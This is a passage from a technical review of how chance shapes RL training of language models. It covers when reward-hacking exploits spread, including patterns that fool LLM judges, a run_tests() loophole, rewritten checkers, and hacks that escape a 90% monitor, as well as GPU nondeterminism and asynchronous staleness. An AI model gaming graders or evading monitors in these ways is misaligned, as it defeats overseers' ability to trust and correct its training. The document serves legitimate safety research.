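| Claim of proof (1.8%), fake system notice (2.0%) | 0 | Claim of proof | 60 | None |
| Same | 1 | Claim of proof | 50 | None |

The pattern with the higher exposure won in all six runs, as the researchers had predicted before training. The two seeds in each pair had the same winner, and their onsets were at most one test apart. Initial exposures were between 3.2 and 4.6, so luck could have little effect on the first exploit.

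The second exploit was much less predictable. In the first pair, the judge accepted the claim of proof on 90% of problems and the claim of authority on 61%. The claim of proof took over under seed 1 but disappeared under seed 0, even though its initial exposure was higher under seed 0 (1.35 compared with 0.89). In the second pair, the two patterns took hold 10 steps apart under one seed and 130 steps apart under the other.

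The advantage formula explains why a takeover is possible. At first, the judge accepts about a fifth of the responses, so nearly any string that it often wrongly accepts becomes more common, and the one with the highest exposure grows fastest. Once that string fills most of each group, the group's average acceptance approaches the string's own. Only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can then grow, and only if the policy still produces it. That pattern may be very rare by then, so the outcome again depends on a few draws. In all six main and further runs where a second pattern took hold, the judge accepted it more often than the first.

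Lyu and colleagues also repeated four of the main runs with a rule blocking the pattern that had originally taken over. In three of them, the pattern with the highest remaining exposure took over instead. In the fourth, that pattern was a fake system notice, which never spread. The judge accepted it on 30% of problems, barely more than the 26% of ordinary responses it accepted. Blocking the original pattern delayed the first exploit by only 10 or 20 steps, because another pattern could replace it.

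### Why only hard problems led to hacking

Every exploit that took hold did so on the hard problems, which the base policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. In seven of the 12 pairs of core runs that differed only in the problem set, an exploit took hold on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse happened in none. On the easy problems, even patterns with an exposure of 9.4 did not spread.

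The judges accepted the planted patterns about 15% of the time on both hard and easy problems. But the judges that were open to exploitation accepted 19–23% of all responses on hard problems and 61–67% on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. Lyu and colleagues found that propensity multiplied by the expected advantage was even better than exposure at separating the patterns that took hold from the rest. However, the hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so they may have differed in more than difficulty.

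These results come from one small policy with planted exploits. Rare exploits that a model finds by itself may behave differently, especially if a few rewards are enough to make them common.

### Rare words and single runs

Prime Intellect ran a simpler version of the experiment in May 2026. It asked its one-billion-parameter model for a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one particular word. Each run lasted 100 steps with a batch of 128. The exposures in the table assume that this means 128 rollouts per step:

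| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Exposure per step | Steps until half of the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |

Prime Intellect concluded that no hack is rare enough to be safe, and that rare hacks only take longer to emerge. The table supports this down to a rate of 0.16%, which is still well above the range where chance decides whether a run samples the hack at all. A word with a frequency of one in 100 million would almost certainly never appear in 12,800 stories, so training would have nothing to reinforce.

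Here too, the company reports only one result per setting, so each row is probably a single run. The starting frequencies are also uncertain. The three lowest exactly match one, two and three appearances in 640 stories. If they came from those counts, the true frequency of "Tuesday" could be anywhere from 0.004% to 0.87%, and "Tuesday" may not have been rarer than "copper". The general trend is clear, but the gap between 45 steps and more than 100 could easily be due to chance.

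The relationship is also flatter than the one Lyu and colleagues found. "Copper" had about a twenty-fifth of the exposure of "forgotten" but took only four times as long. Part of the reason may be that Prime Intellect counted the steps until the word reached 50%, whereas Lyu and colleagues recorded when an exploit began to spread. In Prime Intellect's runs with the word "silver", the rise alone, from almost nothing to half of the texts, took about 20 steps.

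Single runs are a bigger problem for its experiments with instructions. The model took 64 steps to adopt "silver" without an extra instruction, 41 when told not to write about metals, and 51 when told that it could optimise for any scoring pattern. A three-billion-parameter model also adopted the word sooner when told not to write about metals (53 steps compared with 66), but when given permission to optimise, it hadn't adopted the word by step 100. The ban's effect is a little more believable because it appeared in both models. The permission had opposite effects, and without repeats we can't tell whether the models really differed or the difference was due to chance in one run.

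*Countdown-Code* accidentally raised models' propensity to hack by fine-tuning them on data from a stronger model that had occasionally cheated. Of these examples, 1.2% contained a hack. Two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning without this fine-tuning. Others also learned to after it, including two whose hacking rates rose from almost zero to 80–90% during training. When the researchers varied the share of hacking examples but kept the total number fixed, the models with 5% began hacking later than those with 10% or 20%.

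Fine-tuning also influenced which exploit a model learned. One model fine-tuned on the cheating examples almost always rewrote the checker, as the examples did. A model that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle's target number instead. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a policy first learns the exploit it already tends to produce, provided the grader accepts it. But *Countdown-Code* doesn't report repeated runs, so a model that didn't learn to cheat may have avoided it only by chance.

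### An exploit that every run found

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, built an environment in which a four-billion-parameter model discovers an exploit without planted examples. The environment has the same run_tests() loophole as the main environment of Deng and colleagues. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. The first row of the search table uses this rate, with 256 rollouts per step and 200 steps.

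The outcome matches that row. Hacks overtook correct solutions after about 80 to 100 steps in every run without a countermeasure. There were only three such runs, but in a follow-up by the same researchers, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), all ten unmonitored runs on the standard problems learned the exploit.

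The simple growth model gives a rough estimate of how much the timing should vary. With an exposure of 0.23, a takeover after about 90 steps implies that each reward raises the propensity by about 5%, which would make the relative spread about 16%. But the 0.09% includes failed attempts, which earn nothing extra. If only a quarter of attempts succeeded, each reward would have to raise the propensity by about 24%, and the spread would be around 33%. That lies between the two estimates (28% and 46%) for Deng and colleagues' repeated runs with a random prompt order, so luck in the early draws could plausibly account for much of the variation in those runs.

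In the same model, luck matters over only a narrow range of propensities when an exploit needs many rewards to spread. If each reward adds 5%, an exploit with a propensity of about 0.0004 takes 200 steps to spread. In a run of that length, luck would decide the outcome only for propensities between roughly 0.0003 and 0.0005. An exploit twice as common would spread in nearly every run, and one half as common in almost none. In the search phase, by contrast, luck decided the outcome across propensities that differed by a factor of nearly 60. However, the model ignores losses between rewards, which would make early luck more important for an exploit whose gains barely offset its losses.

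### When runs with the same settings split

Outcomes varied more when *Steering RL Training* added a monitor that looked for hacks. The researchers trained three runs for each countermeasure. When a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy was used to penalize hacking, one run still learned to hack. Removing suspicious rollouts from training failed in one run when the monitor used the model's internal activity, and in two when the monitor was a language model. Most runs ended with hacking in either almost none or 40–60% of responses on the test problems.

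A countermeasure can make a run's outcome depend on chance again, as the 90% monitor shows. The penalty cancelled the reward for passing the tests, so a detected hack earned 0.5 points, the same as an ordinary wrong answer. The one hack in ten that the monitor missed earned the full 3.5. This cut the exposure to at most 0.023 rewarded hacks per step, or four or five over the whole run at the initial rate. With so few rewarded hacks, it matters a great deal whether they come early or late.

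In the run that failed, the monitor missed a few hacks around step 50, and the average reward for hacks rose above that of the other responses. By step 100, about a fifth of the rollouts were hacks. They earned 0.8 points on average (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5), still more than an honest failure, so training kept reinforcing them. With only three runs per condition, the true failure rate could be from about 1% to 91%.

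The follow-up found a similar split without any monitor. All ten runs learned to hack on the standard problems, which the untrained model solved 20% of the time. When Wong and colleagues used a set with easier problems, which the untrained model solved 49% of the time, only six of ten runs learned to hack, and hacking took over about 70 steps later on average. A gap of ten runs to six or larger would arise by chance about one time in eleven, so the delay is stronger evidence that easier problems help. The comparison slightly favours the easy set, because a run counted as hacking only once hacks outnumbered correct solutions.

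The four runs without hacking probably drew the exploit at some point. Even if it was ten times rarer on the easier problems, each run would have drawn it about nine times on average over its 400 steps. A simple delay doesn't explain the lack of hacking, because the hacking rates barely changed when the researchers continued the runs on the easy problems to 800 steps.

These runs probably diverged during the reinforcement phase. When honest solutions are common, each successful hack has a smaller advantage, and a run that samples few hacks early on may become good enough at the task that the exploit would add little reward. Rollout sampling may have caused the split, but each seed also put the problems in a different order, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

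## Numerical differences from GPU kernels and inference engines

A seed fixes the random numbers used to sample tokens, but not the rounding in the token probabilities. In Nagarajan and colleagues' experiments, rounding differences alone made Breakout agents diverge. In a language model, they can change some of the rollouts in the first step.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store numbers with a limited number of significant digits, and the resulting rounding can make a total depend on how the additions are grouped. Rounded addition is therefore not associative, unlike exact addition, where grouping doesn't affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

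Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives a more extreme example. The lab took eight numbers that add up to exactly zero, shuffled them 10,000 times, and added them in each order. It got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

Language models usually train in BF16, a 16-bit format with eight binary digits of precision, so the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008. GPU programs usually add in a more precise format and round the total to BF16 at the end, which removes most differences caused by the order of addition. But if a total lies almost exactly halfway between two BF16 numbers, a difference in its last digits can change which one it rounds to, and every later layer then computes from a different value.

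### What changes the order

Thinking Machines Lab showed that atomic additions, the usual explanation, are not the reason language models generate different text from the same prompt. In an atomic addition, a GPU's cores work in parallel and add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. The kernels (small GPU programs, one for each kind of operation) that generate text normally don't use atomic additions, and repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives the same bits every time.

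Atomic additions can still affect the weight update, because a common kernel for computing attention gradients uses them. Two runs with identical rollouts may therefore compute slightly different gradients. The Adam optimizer can enlarge this difference. If rounding flips the sign of a gradient close to zero, Adam's first step moves that weight just as far in the opposite direction.

During generation, numerical differences come mainly from changes in batch size. The engine processes many responses at once, and its kernels divide the work according to the number of responses. Each core can calculate whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but with a small batch this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and add the partial results. The probabilities for one response therefore depend slightly on how many other responses the engine is processing.

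On a public server, the number of requests processed together depends on how many other people are using it. A training job has the engine to itself, and Thinking Machines Lab points out that a server given exactly the same requests returns the same output. A simple job that always submits its prompts together could repeat its rollouts if the engine also groups them the same way each time. This is probably harder when a rollout waits for a tool or another program, because requests then reach the engine at slightly different times from run to run.

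The number of GPUs also affects numerical results. Tensor parallelism splits a model's weight matrices across several GPUs. In some layers, each GPU calculates part of every sum, and the GPUs then add their parts together. Using eight GPUs instead of four produces eight partial sums instead of four, which changes the order of addition. The number of GPUs is normally a setting, not random, but it can change when someone repeats a run on another cluster.

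In mixture-of-experts models, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks, and the token then passes through different weights. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that if each expert can take only a limited number of tokens, the expert that a token gets may also depend on what else is in the batch.

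### One question asked 1,000 times

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The temperature was 0, so sampling added no randomness. The lab still got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". At temperature 0, rounding can change a token only if the top two candidates are almost tied, but a text of 1,000 tokens evidently contains enough near-ties to produce dozens of versions.

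The lab then replaced the kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A standard attention kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250, or into some other number of parts, depending on how many cores are free. The new attention kernel always uses blocks of 256, so it splits the same tokens into three blocks of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

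Making generation repeatable slowed it down. In a separate test with an eight-billion-parameter model, the standard engine took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short responses. The batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and 42 after the lab improved the attention kernel. The lab had put little work into speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode, built on the same kernels, for the widely used engine SGLang.

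Batch-invariant kernels don't remove the numerical differences caused by changing the number of GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics problems in 12 configurations, pairing each of three batch sizes with one, two, four or eight GPUs. All configurations used the same random seeds and allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens.

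With standard kernels, the 12 configurations gave 12 different responses to every problem. Batch-invariant kernels reduced this to an average of 7.87. With these kernels, batch size no longer affected the responses on one or two GPUs, but it still did on four and eight. The number of GPUs always affected the responses.

Fixing the order of addition as a tree reduced the number of distinct responses to one. The kernels add the first partial result to the second and the third to the fourth, then add those two totals, and so on. Each GPU calculates one branch of the tree, so the order is the same however many GPUs there are. Generation took 22–63% longer than with standard kernels.

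### How a rounding difference changes a rollout

Suppose two runs have the same weights and use the same random numbers, but rounding gives them slightly different probabilities for the next token, p and q. The total variation distance between them is

TV = ½ × sum over all tokens of |p(token) − q(token)|

The probability that the two runs draw different tokens is at least TV, however the engine turns random numbers into tokens. In the earlier example, a chance of one in 100,000 per draw changed about four tokens in a step of 390,000 draws.

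Measured rates of token differences can be far higher. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to let customers check that a company runs the model it advertises. In their method, a verifier repeats the company's calculation with the same random numbers and compares each token given the same preceding text, so one changed token doesn't cause others. For Qwen3-8B, the spread of the results implies that about 0.8% of tokens differed even when the company had done everything correctly. With entirely different random numbers, only 21% differed, because the model is nearly certain about most tokens.

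At a rate of 0.8%, a rollout of 1,000 tokens would contain eight changes on average, and only about one rollout in 3,000 would have none. The lowest rate was about 0.1%, for a mixture-of-experts model on matching hardware. Even at that rate, about 60% of rollouts of this length would contain at least one change.

Two training runs on the same machines may differ less than this. The verifier processes the whole response at once, while the company's engine generates it token by token, so their arithmetic differs in more than batch size. Zhang, Ding and colleagues' test of 12 configurations is closer to training, because they compared complete responses from the same engine. Changing only the batch size changed every long response from Qwen3-8B.

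Numerical noise therefore acts mostly by redrawing the samples, at a speed that depends on how often it changes a token. At a rate of one token in 100,000, about 252 of the 256 rollouts in the first step would be the same in both runs, so a rare exploit in one batch would almost certainly be in the other. At 0.8%, the average rollout changes after about 125 tokens, so whether an exploit that depends on a later choice appears is effectively a new random draw. At this higher rate, a shared seed still fixes the prompt order and the initial weights, but very little of the randomness in sampling.

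### When the engine and the trainer disagree

Training-inference mismatch arises because the rollout engine and the trainer are usually different programs. An engine such as vLLM is built to write text quickly, so its kernels differ from the trainer's, and the two often use different numbers of GPUs. For a single token, the size of the mismatch is

δ = log π_trainer − log π_engine

where π is the probability that each program gives to the token from the same weights.

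Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, found that δ was small on average but close to 1 for some tokens. A δ of 1 means that one program assigns the token 2.7 times the probability that the other does. In one response, the engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer's most probable continuation was a colon and a line break.

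Small differences also add up over a long response. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) measured an average total log-probability difference of 3.65 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose responses averaged about 5,600 tokens. With a difference of that size, the trainer assigns a typical response a probability about 38 times lower than the engine does.

With the simplest update formula, the mismatch makes each update slightly wrong, because the formula assumes that the trainer's own probabilities produced the rollouts.

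The mismatch between the inference engine and the trainer is a different problem from noise between runs, because a repeatable engine can still differ from the trainer by the same amount every time. Batch-invariant kernels in the engine remove one kind of noise, but they remove the mismatch only if the trainer does the same arithmetic.

Thinking Machines Lab tested this by training an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in three ways. The first run used ordinary kernels with no correction, and its reward collapsed at around step 318. The second run corrected for the mismatch by weighting the update according to the ratio between the engine's and the trainer's probabilities, and it trained smoothly. In the third run, the engine and the trainer produced bitwise identical probabilities, and training was smooth without any correction.

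Zhang, Ding and colleagues compared the same kinds of kernel on school mathematics. They ran the engine on four GPUs and used a trainer that didn't split its sums across them. The model solved 60% of problems after training with standard kernels, 68% with batch-invariant kernels, and 73% with the tree kernels, which completely removed the mismatch between engine and trainer. They report one result per setting, so chance could explain part of these gaps.

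### Training without any mismatch

Zhong and colleagues made the most thorough comparison. They built an inference engine, VeXact, that uses the trainer's own model code and batch-invariant kernels, so the engine and the trainer compute bitwise identical probabilities. They then ran the same training jobs with VeXact and with vLLM.

The first set of experiments used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch of rollouts. The larger model was a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 64 GPUs. The second set used GRPO with four updates per batch on a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

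When GRPO makes several updates from one batch, it multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its old one. The old probability can come from the trainer, which recalculates it, or directly from the engine. The researchers tried both:

| Training job | Training reward with vLLM | Training reward with VeXact |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, 30 billion parameters | Rose to 0.574, then fell to 0.255 after step 280 | Reached 0.753 |
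| GRPO, trainer recalculates old probabilities | Fell from 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650, partly recovered, and was near zero after step 1,665 | About 0.93 |
| GRPO, old probabilities from the engine | Fell to about 0.4 | About 0.93 |

In the vLLM run, the larger model also became worse at problems outside its training set. Its score on a mathematics competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067, while the VeXact run reached 0.534.

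The two versions of GRPO seem to fail for different reasons. If the trainer recalculates the old probabilities, the ratio is measured against a distribution that didn't generate the rollouts, and the resulting error differs between tokens with positive and negative advantages. Taking the old probabilities from the engine avoids this, but the gradient is still computed on the trainer's version of the model, and an update that helps there may not help in the engine. In the first ten steps of a test on school mathematics, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the sign of their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

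Measures of how far the policy moves in each update, which many researchers monitor, can miss the problem. When the trainer recalculated the old probabilities, these measures looked normal for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling.

Zhong and colleagues repeated the GRPO comparison with two more seeds and with a small Llama model, and reached the same conclusion each time, so the collapse was not specific to one seed. In these jobs the mismatch behaved like a constant distortion, which makes it a poor explanation for why one run fails when an identically configured run doesn't.

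They also tested corrections that leave the engine unchanged. The best ones capped each token's correction weight and discarded whole responses with too much accumulated mismatch. Runs with these corrections followed the VeXact run closely. However, discarding responses loses some useful training signal, and the thresholds would have been hard to set without VeXact as a reference.

### Cheaper ways to reduce the mismatch

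One option is to switch from BF16 to FP16, which also uses 16 bits but assigns more of them to precision and fewer to range, making its rounding steps eight times finer. Ke and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Qi and others in which this switch reduced the mismatch and made reinforcement learning more stable.

Ke and colleagues kept BF16 and looked at where each program rounds. Compiling a model often combines several operations into one kernel, which keeps the intermediate results in 32-bit precision and rounds to BF16 only at the end. Uncompiled code runs the operations separately and rounds after each one, so the two versions can return different BF16 numbers.

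In one experiment, training was stable when the inference engine and trainer were both compiled or both uncompiled, and it collapsed when only one was compiled. With an uncompiled trainer, switching the engine from compiled to less precise uncompiled code made training stable again, so agreement between the engine and trainer mattered more than the engine's precision.

They then made the trainer round numbers at the same points as the engine in three parts of the network: the code that encodes each token's position, an activation function, and a normalisation step. In tests on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all four collapsed with the standard set-up and none did after the change. Changing only the position code also prevented collapse in all four models. It added at most about 2% to the trainer's computing time, compared with 5–11% for changing all three parts.

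In a test on fixed weights, changing the position code reduced the average mismatch by 22% for one model and only 3.4% for another, yet both then trained without collapsing. The average mismatch is therefore a poor guide to whether a run will collapse. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in some parts of the network may affect the updates much more than errors in others, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

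### Is rounding really the problem?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that researchers should treat the mismatch as an optimisation problem. When they trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, accuracy collapsed at around step 300 as the mismatch rose sharply. If rounding errors were just background noise, the mismatch should have stayed roughly constant. With a learning rate ten times lower, the mismatch stayed small.

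Their explanation is that noisy updates push the weights into regions where the model is more sensitive to rounding, which makes the next updates noisier, and that longer responses add to the problem. They prove that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to the square of the response length, so tripling the length raises this limit ninefold. In their runs, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000–4,000 within a few steps, long before the collapse.

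They used this growth as a warning signal. In the four-billion-parameter model, the signal appeared around step 110. Halving the learning rate every 204 steps, down to a tenth of its original value, prevented the collapse, and so did halving it every 125 steps. Halving it every 250 steps only delayed the collapse. A similar schedule worked for an eight-billion-parameter model. In their experiment, the run collapsed with FP16 much as it had with BF16.

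Most of this is compatible with the VeXact results. Zhong and colleagues stabilized training by removing the mismatch, without lowering the learning rate, and Zhang, Li and colleagues did so by lowering the learning rate while the source of the mismatch remained. The collapse apparently requires both rounding errors and updates large enough to amplify them. The FP16 results do conflict. FP16 reduces rounding errors but doesn't eliminate them, so whether it is enough to prevent collapse may depend on the model, the learning rate and the length of the run.

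### Could rounding decide whether a run finds an exploit?

None of these studies measured how numerical differences affect finding an exploit. Their reinforcement learning experiments all used mathematics problems and mostly measured stability and accuracy. What follows is therefore an inference from the mechanism.

Numerical noise between runs could plausibly determine whether a run finds an exploit, but only where luck in sampling could do so anyway. The noise changes which rollouts are sampled without making exploits more or less likely on average. On the easier problems used by Wong and colleagues, six of ten runs learned to hack. If they had repeated a single seed ten times on those problems, probably only some of the repeats would have learned to hack, unless the software was bitwise repeatable.

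A mismatch could also change how often an exploit appears in the rollouts, because the engine generates them from its own probabilities rather than the trainer's. If the mismatch were large at the token where an exploit begins, the engine might produce the exploit two or three times as often as the trainer's probabilities would suggest. For an exploit near the threshold in the simple growth model, a factor of two could raise the share of runs that learn it from almost none to almost all. Most tokens have a far smaller mismatch, though. The effect would also be similar in every run with the same software, so it could help explain why two laboratories get different results from the same recipe, but not why two runs in one laboratory do.

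Finally, a run that collapses early may never learn an exploit. This probably did not affect many of the published experiments, because most of the collapses began at around step 280 or later, whereas hacks overtook correct solutions after 80 to 100 steps in the first experiments of Wong and colleagues. It could matter more for rare exploits in long runs. Collapse and hacking are usually easy to tell apart, because the training reward falls when a run collapses and normally rises when the policy learns to hack.

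## Stale rollouts and timing in asynchronous training

In synchronous training, the rollout engine and the trainer alternate. All rollouts come from the current policy, but the slowest response delays everything else. In the workloads that *DORA* (2026) describes, the longest 1% of responses are more than ten times as long as the median. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source training libraries, estimates that a single H100 GPU would need 3.7 hours to generate 512 responses of 32,000 tokens each with a 32-billion-parameter model.

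Asynchronous training runs the engine and the trainer at the same time on separate GPUs. Finished rollouts go into a queue, and the trainer takes a batch whenever enough are ready. This saves a lot of time, but the trainer learns from rollouts generated by older policies, and the speed of the machines affects which rollouts it learns from.

### Inside the queue

Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, describe a fully asynchronous system. A rollout passes through it like this:

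1. A controller sends a prompt to a rollout worker, which starts writing with the newest weights it has.
2. If newer weights arrive before the response is finished, the worker pauses, loads them, reprocesses the text so far, and continues. A single response can therefore contain tokens from several policy versions.
3. A separate service grades the finished response, and the controller puts it in the queue.
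4. The trainer takes the oldest rollouts first until its batch is full. It uses each rollout once, updates the weights, and sends them to the workers.

To stop the workers from running too far ahead, the controller starts a new rollout only if

⌊(N − 1)/B⌋ ≤ i + η

where N is the total number of rollouts including the new one, B is the batch size, i is the number of the current policy version, and η is the maximum staleness. The half-brackets mean rounding down. With a batch size of 512 and η = 4, the controller can have started up to 7,680 rollouts by version 10. The trainer has used 5,120 of them, so up to five batches can be in progress or waiting. With η = 0, training is synchronous.

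Other libraries handle new weights differently. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) loads the new weights between one token and the next and continues without reprocessing the earlier text. Some systems abort and resubmit unfinished responses, and others wait for them to finish. Hugging Face describes AReaL as letting running responses finish, which differs from the AReaL paper, so the behaviour may depend on the software version.

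Libraries also differ in how they treat old rollouts. Some label each rollout with its policy version and discard it once it is too old. Others limit the length of the queue or keep old rollouts but change their weight in the update.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) splits a rollout's staleness into the part that builds up during writing and the part that builds up in the queue. Suppose version 10 of the model writes the first half of a response and version 11 writes the second half. The trainer is at version 12 when the response is finished and at version 15 when it trains on the response. The tokens are on average 1.5 versions old at completion, and three more updates happen while the response is in the queue, so the total staleness is 4.5 versions.

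### What the settings fix and what timing changes

Most of these rules are the same in every run, but their results depend on machine speed:

| Fixed by a setting | Varies with timing |
|---|---|
| Maximum staleness | Actual staleness of each rollout, up to the maximum |
| Order in which prompts enter the system | Order in which responses finish |
| Batch size | Which rollouts are in the batch |
| What happens when new weights arrive | The token at which they arrive |
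| Time limit for a tool or grader | Whether a slow program finishes in time |

In one experiment by Li, Ling and colleagues, the model can run Python programs while working on a mathematics problem. A shared server runs up to 16 programs at once and stops each one after 30 seconds. A program that normally takes 25 seconds could finish in one run and time out in another if the server is busier. After a timeout, the model would receive an error message instead of a result, and the rest of the response would change.

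Grader time-outs could also favor exploits directly. An exploit that exits before the tests or forces them to pass runs almost instantly, while a correct solution may be slow. Suppose the grader would normally accept one exploit and three slow but correct programs in a group of sixteen, giving each an advantage of about 1.7. If the three correct programs time out, the exploit's advantage rises to about 3.9. These figures are calculated from the GRPO formula, not measured.

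### How delay slows an exploit

Suppose an exploit's frequency p grows by 10% per step when training uses fresh rollouts. If the rollouts are D steps old, the growth depends on how often the older policy produced the exploit:

p(t + 1) = p(t) + 0.1 × p(t − D)

After the first few steps, p grows by a constant factor λ per step. Substituting p(t) = λᵗ gives

λ^D × (λ − 1) = 0.1

For D = 8, the solution is about 1.062, so the exploit grows by 6.2% per step:

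| Delay in steps | Growth per step | Doubling time in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 7.3 |
| 1 | 9.2% | 7.9 |
| 4 | 7.5% | 9.6 |
| 8 | 6.2% | 11.5 |
| 16 | 4.8% | 14.9 |

The exploit still spreads at every delay in the table, only later. Starting at 0.1% of rollouts, it reaches 10% after 48 steps without a delay and after about 75 with a delay of eight steps. If both runs stopped at step 60, the exploit would be in about 30% of rollouts without the delay and 4% with it. A researcher might then conclude that staleness had prevented the exploit.

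The exploit can take more steps to double in asynchronous training but less time, because each step is faster. In one comparison by Li, Ling and colleagues, a synchronous step took 97 seconds and an asynchronous step took 26. At those speeds, the exploit would double in about 12 minutes in synchronous training and 5 minutes in asynchronous training with a delay of eight steps. Asynchronous training could therefore lead to more hacking in the same computing time.

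Discarding old rollouts has little effect in this model if the trainer discards them at random and fills the batch with others, because the share of exploits stays the same. Discarding them matters if exploits are more or less likely than other rollouts to be old.

### Importance ratios and rare tokens

Trainers usually correct for stale data with the importance ratio. For each token, this is

ρ = π_new(token) / π_old(token)

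where π_new is the policy being updated and π_old an earlier version. PPO and most versions of GRPO maximise

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where A is the advantage. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. For a token with a positive advantage, the expression stops changing once ρ exceeds the upper limit, so that token no longer contributes to the update. Li, Ling and colleagues set the upper limit at 1.28. A token that started at 50% reaches it at 64%, but one that started at 0.1% reaches it at 0.128%. Clipping therefore allows rare tokens only a tiny absolute rise before they need new rollouts.

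With fresh rollouts and one update per batch, the current policy is the same as the one that generated the rollouts, so clipping does nothing. With stale rollouts, clipping can slow an exploit considerably. Suppose the exploit depends on one unlikely token, and π_old is the policy that generated the rollout eight updates earlier. Once the token is more than 28% more likely than it was under π_old, clipping stops the old rollouts from reinforcing it. This limits growth to about 3.1% per step (1.28^(1/8) ≈ 1.031), half the rate in the delay model. The limit isn't strict, because one large update can overshoot it and training on other tokens can make the exploit more likely.

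*Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that a fixed clipping range works less well as staleness grows. Its method narrows the range for tokens that seem stale, which would slow the exploit further in this example.

Fu and colleagues separate the correction for old data from the limit on the size of the update. They clip relative to the policy just before the current update, π_recent, and multiply the result by π_recent/π_behaviour, where π_behaviour is the policy that wrote the token. In the delay model, this weight removes the delay. The old policy drew the exploit less often, but each draw now counts for more, and on average the two effects cancel out:

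p_old × (p_new / p_old) = p_new

Growth returns to 10% per step, although it becomes noisier because it depends on fewer draws with larger weights.

Trainers often control this noise by truncating the weights, which means replacing any weight above a cap with the cap. Piché and colleagues use a cap of 5. At 10% growth per step, the exploit becomes 2.14 times as likely over eight steps, so this cap has no effect. Even a cap of 2 would reduce growth only to about 9.6% per step. Truncation matters more when a token's probability rises suddenly. If a token became ten times as likely during the delay, a cap of 5 would halve the weight of its earlier rewards.

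Truncation mostly affects unlikely tokens. Tripling a token's odds multiplies a probability of 1% by 2.9, but a probability of 99% by only 1.007. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that a fixed cap therefore concentrates its errors on low-probability tokens. The paper studied differences between the engine and the trainer, but the same arithmetic applies to staleness.

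### Do short exploits get a head start?

Some exploits are very short, such as an empty answer or a lone "{". In asynchronous training, they might finish before honest responses and fill more of the early batches. Only part of this hypothesis has evidence.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that shorter responses tend to finish first and dominate the first training batches. Its developers can discard short responses that arrive early, to keep the model from learning to write overly short ones. They don't report whether any of the early short responses were exploits.

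To see how large the effect could be, suppose 2,560 rollouts start together and the batch size is 256. Exploits make up 1% of the rollouts and take one minute each, while the others take ten. About 26 exploits finish first and all enter the first batch, making up 10% of it. The next nine batches contain almost none, so the average across all ten stays near 1%. Once the queue is running steadily, exploits leave it as often as they enter it, and they are no longer overrepresented.

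GRPO makes it unlikely that a rare exploit will reach the trainer early just because its response is short. The trainer can't calculate advantages until every response in the group is finished, so a short exploit has to wait for the slowest response to the same prompt. Only groups in which nearly all responses are short reach the trainer early. Many trainers also start with a low learning rate, which reduces the effect of the first few batches.

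Discarding old rollouts could cause a more lasting bias. In a test with fixed weights, Li, Ling and colleagues found that groups with lower accuracy tended to be staler, probably because harder problems need longer responses. When they discarded the stalest rollouts, training reward late in the run was higher than in synchronous training, possibly because the remaining problems were easier.

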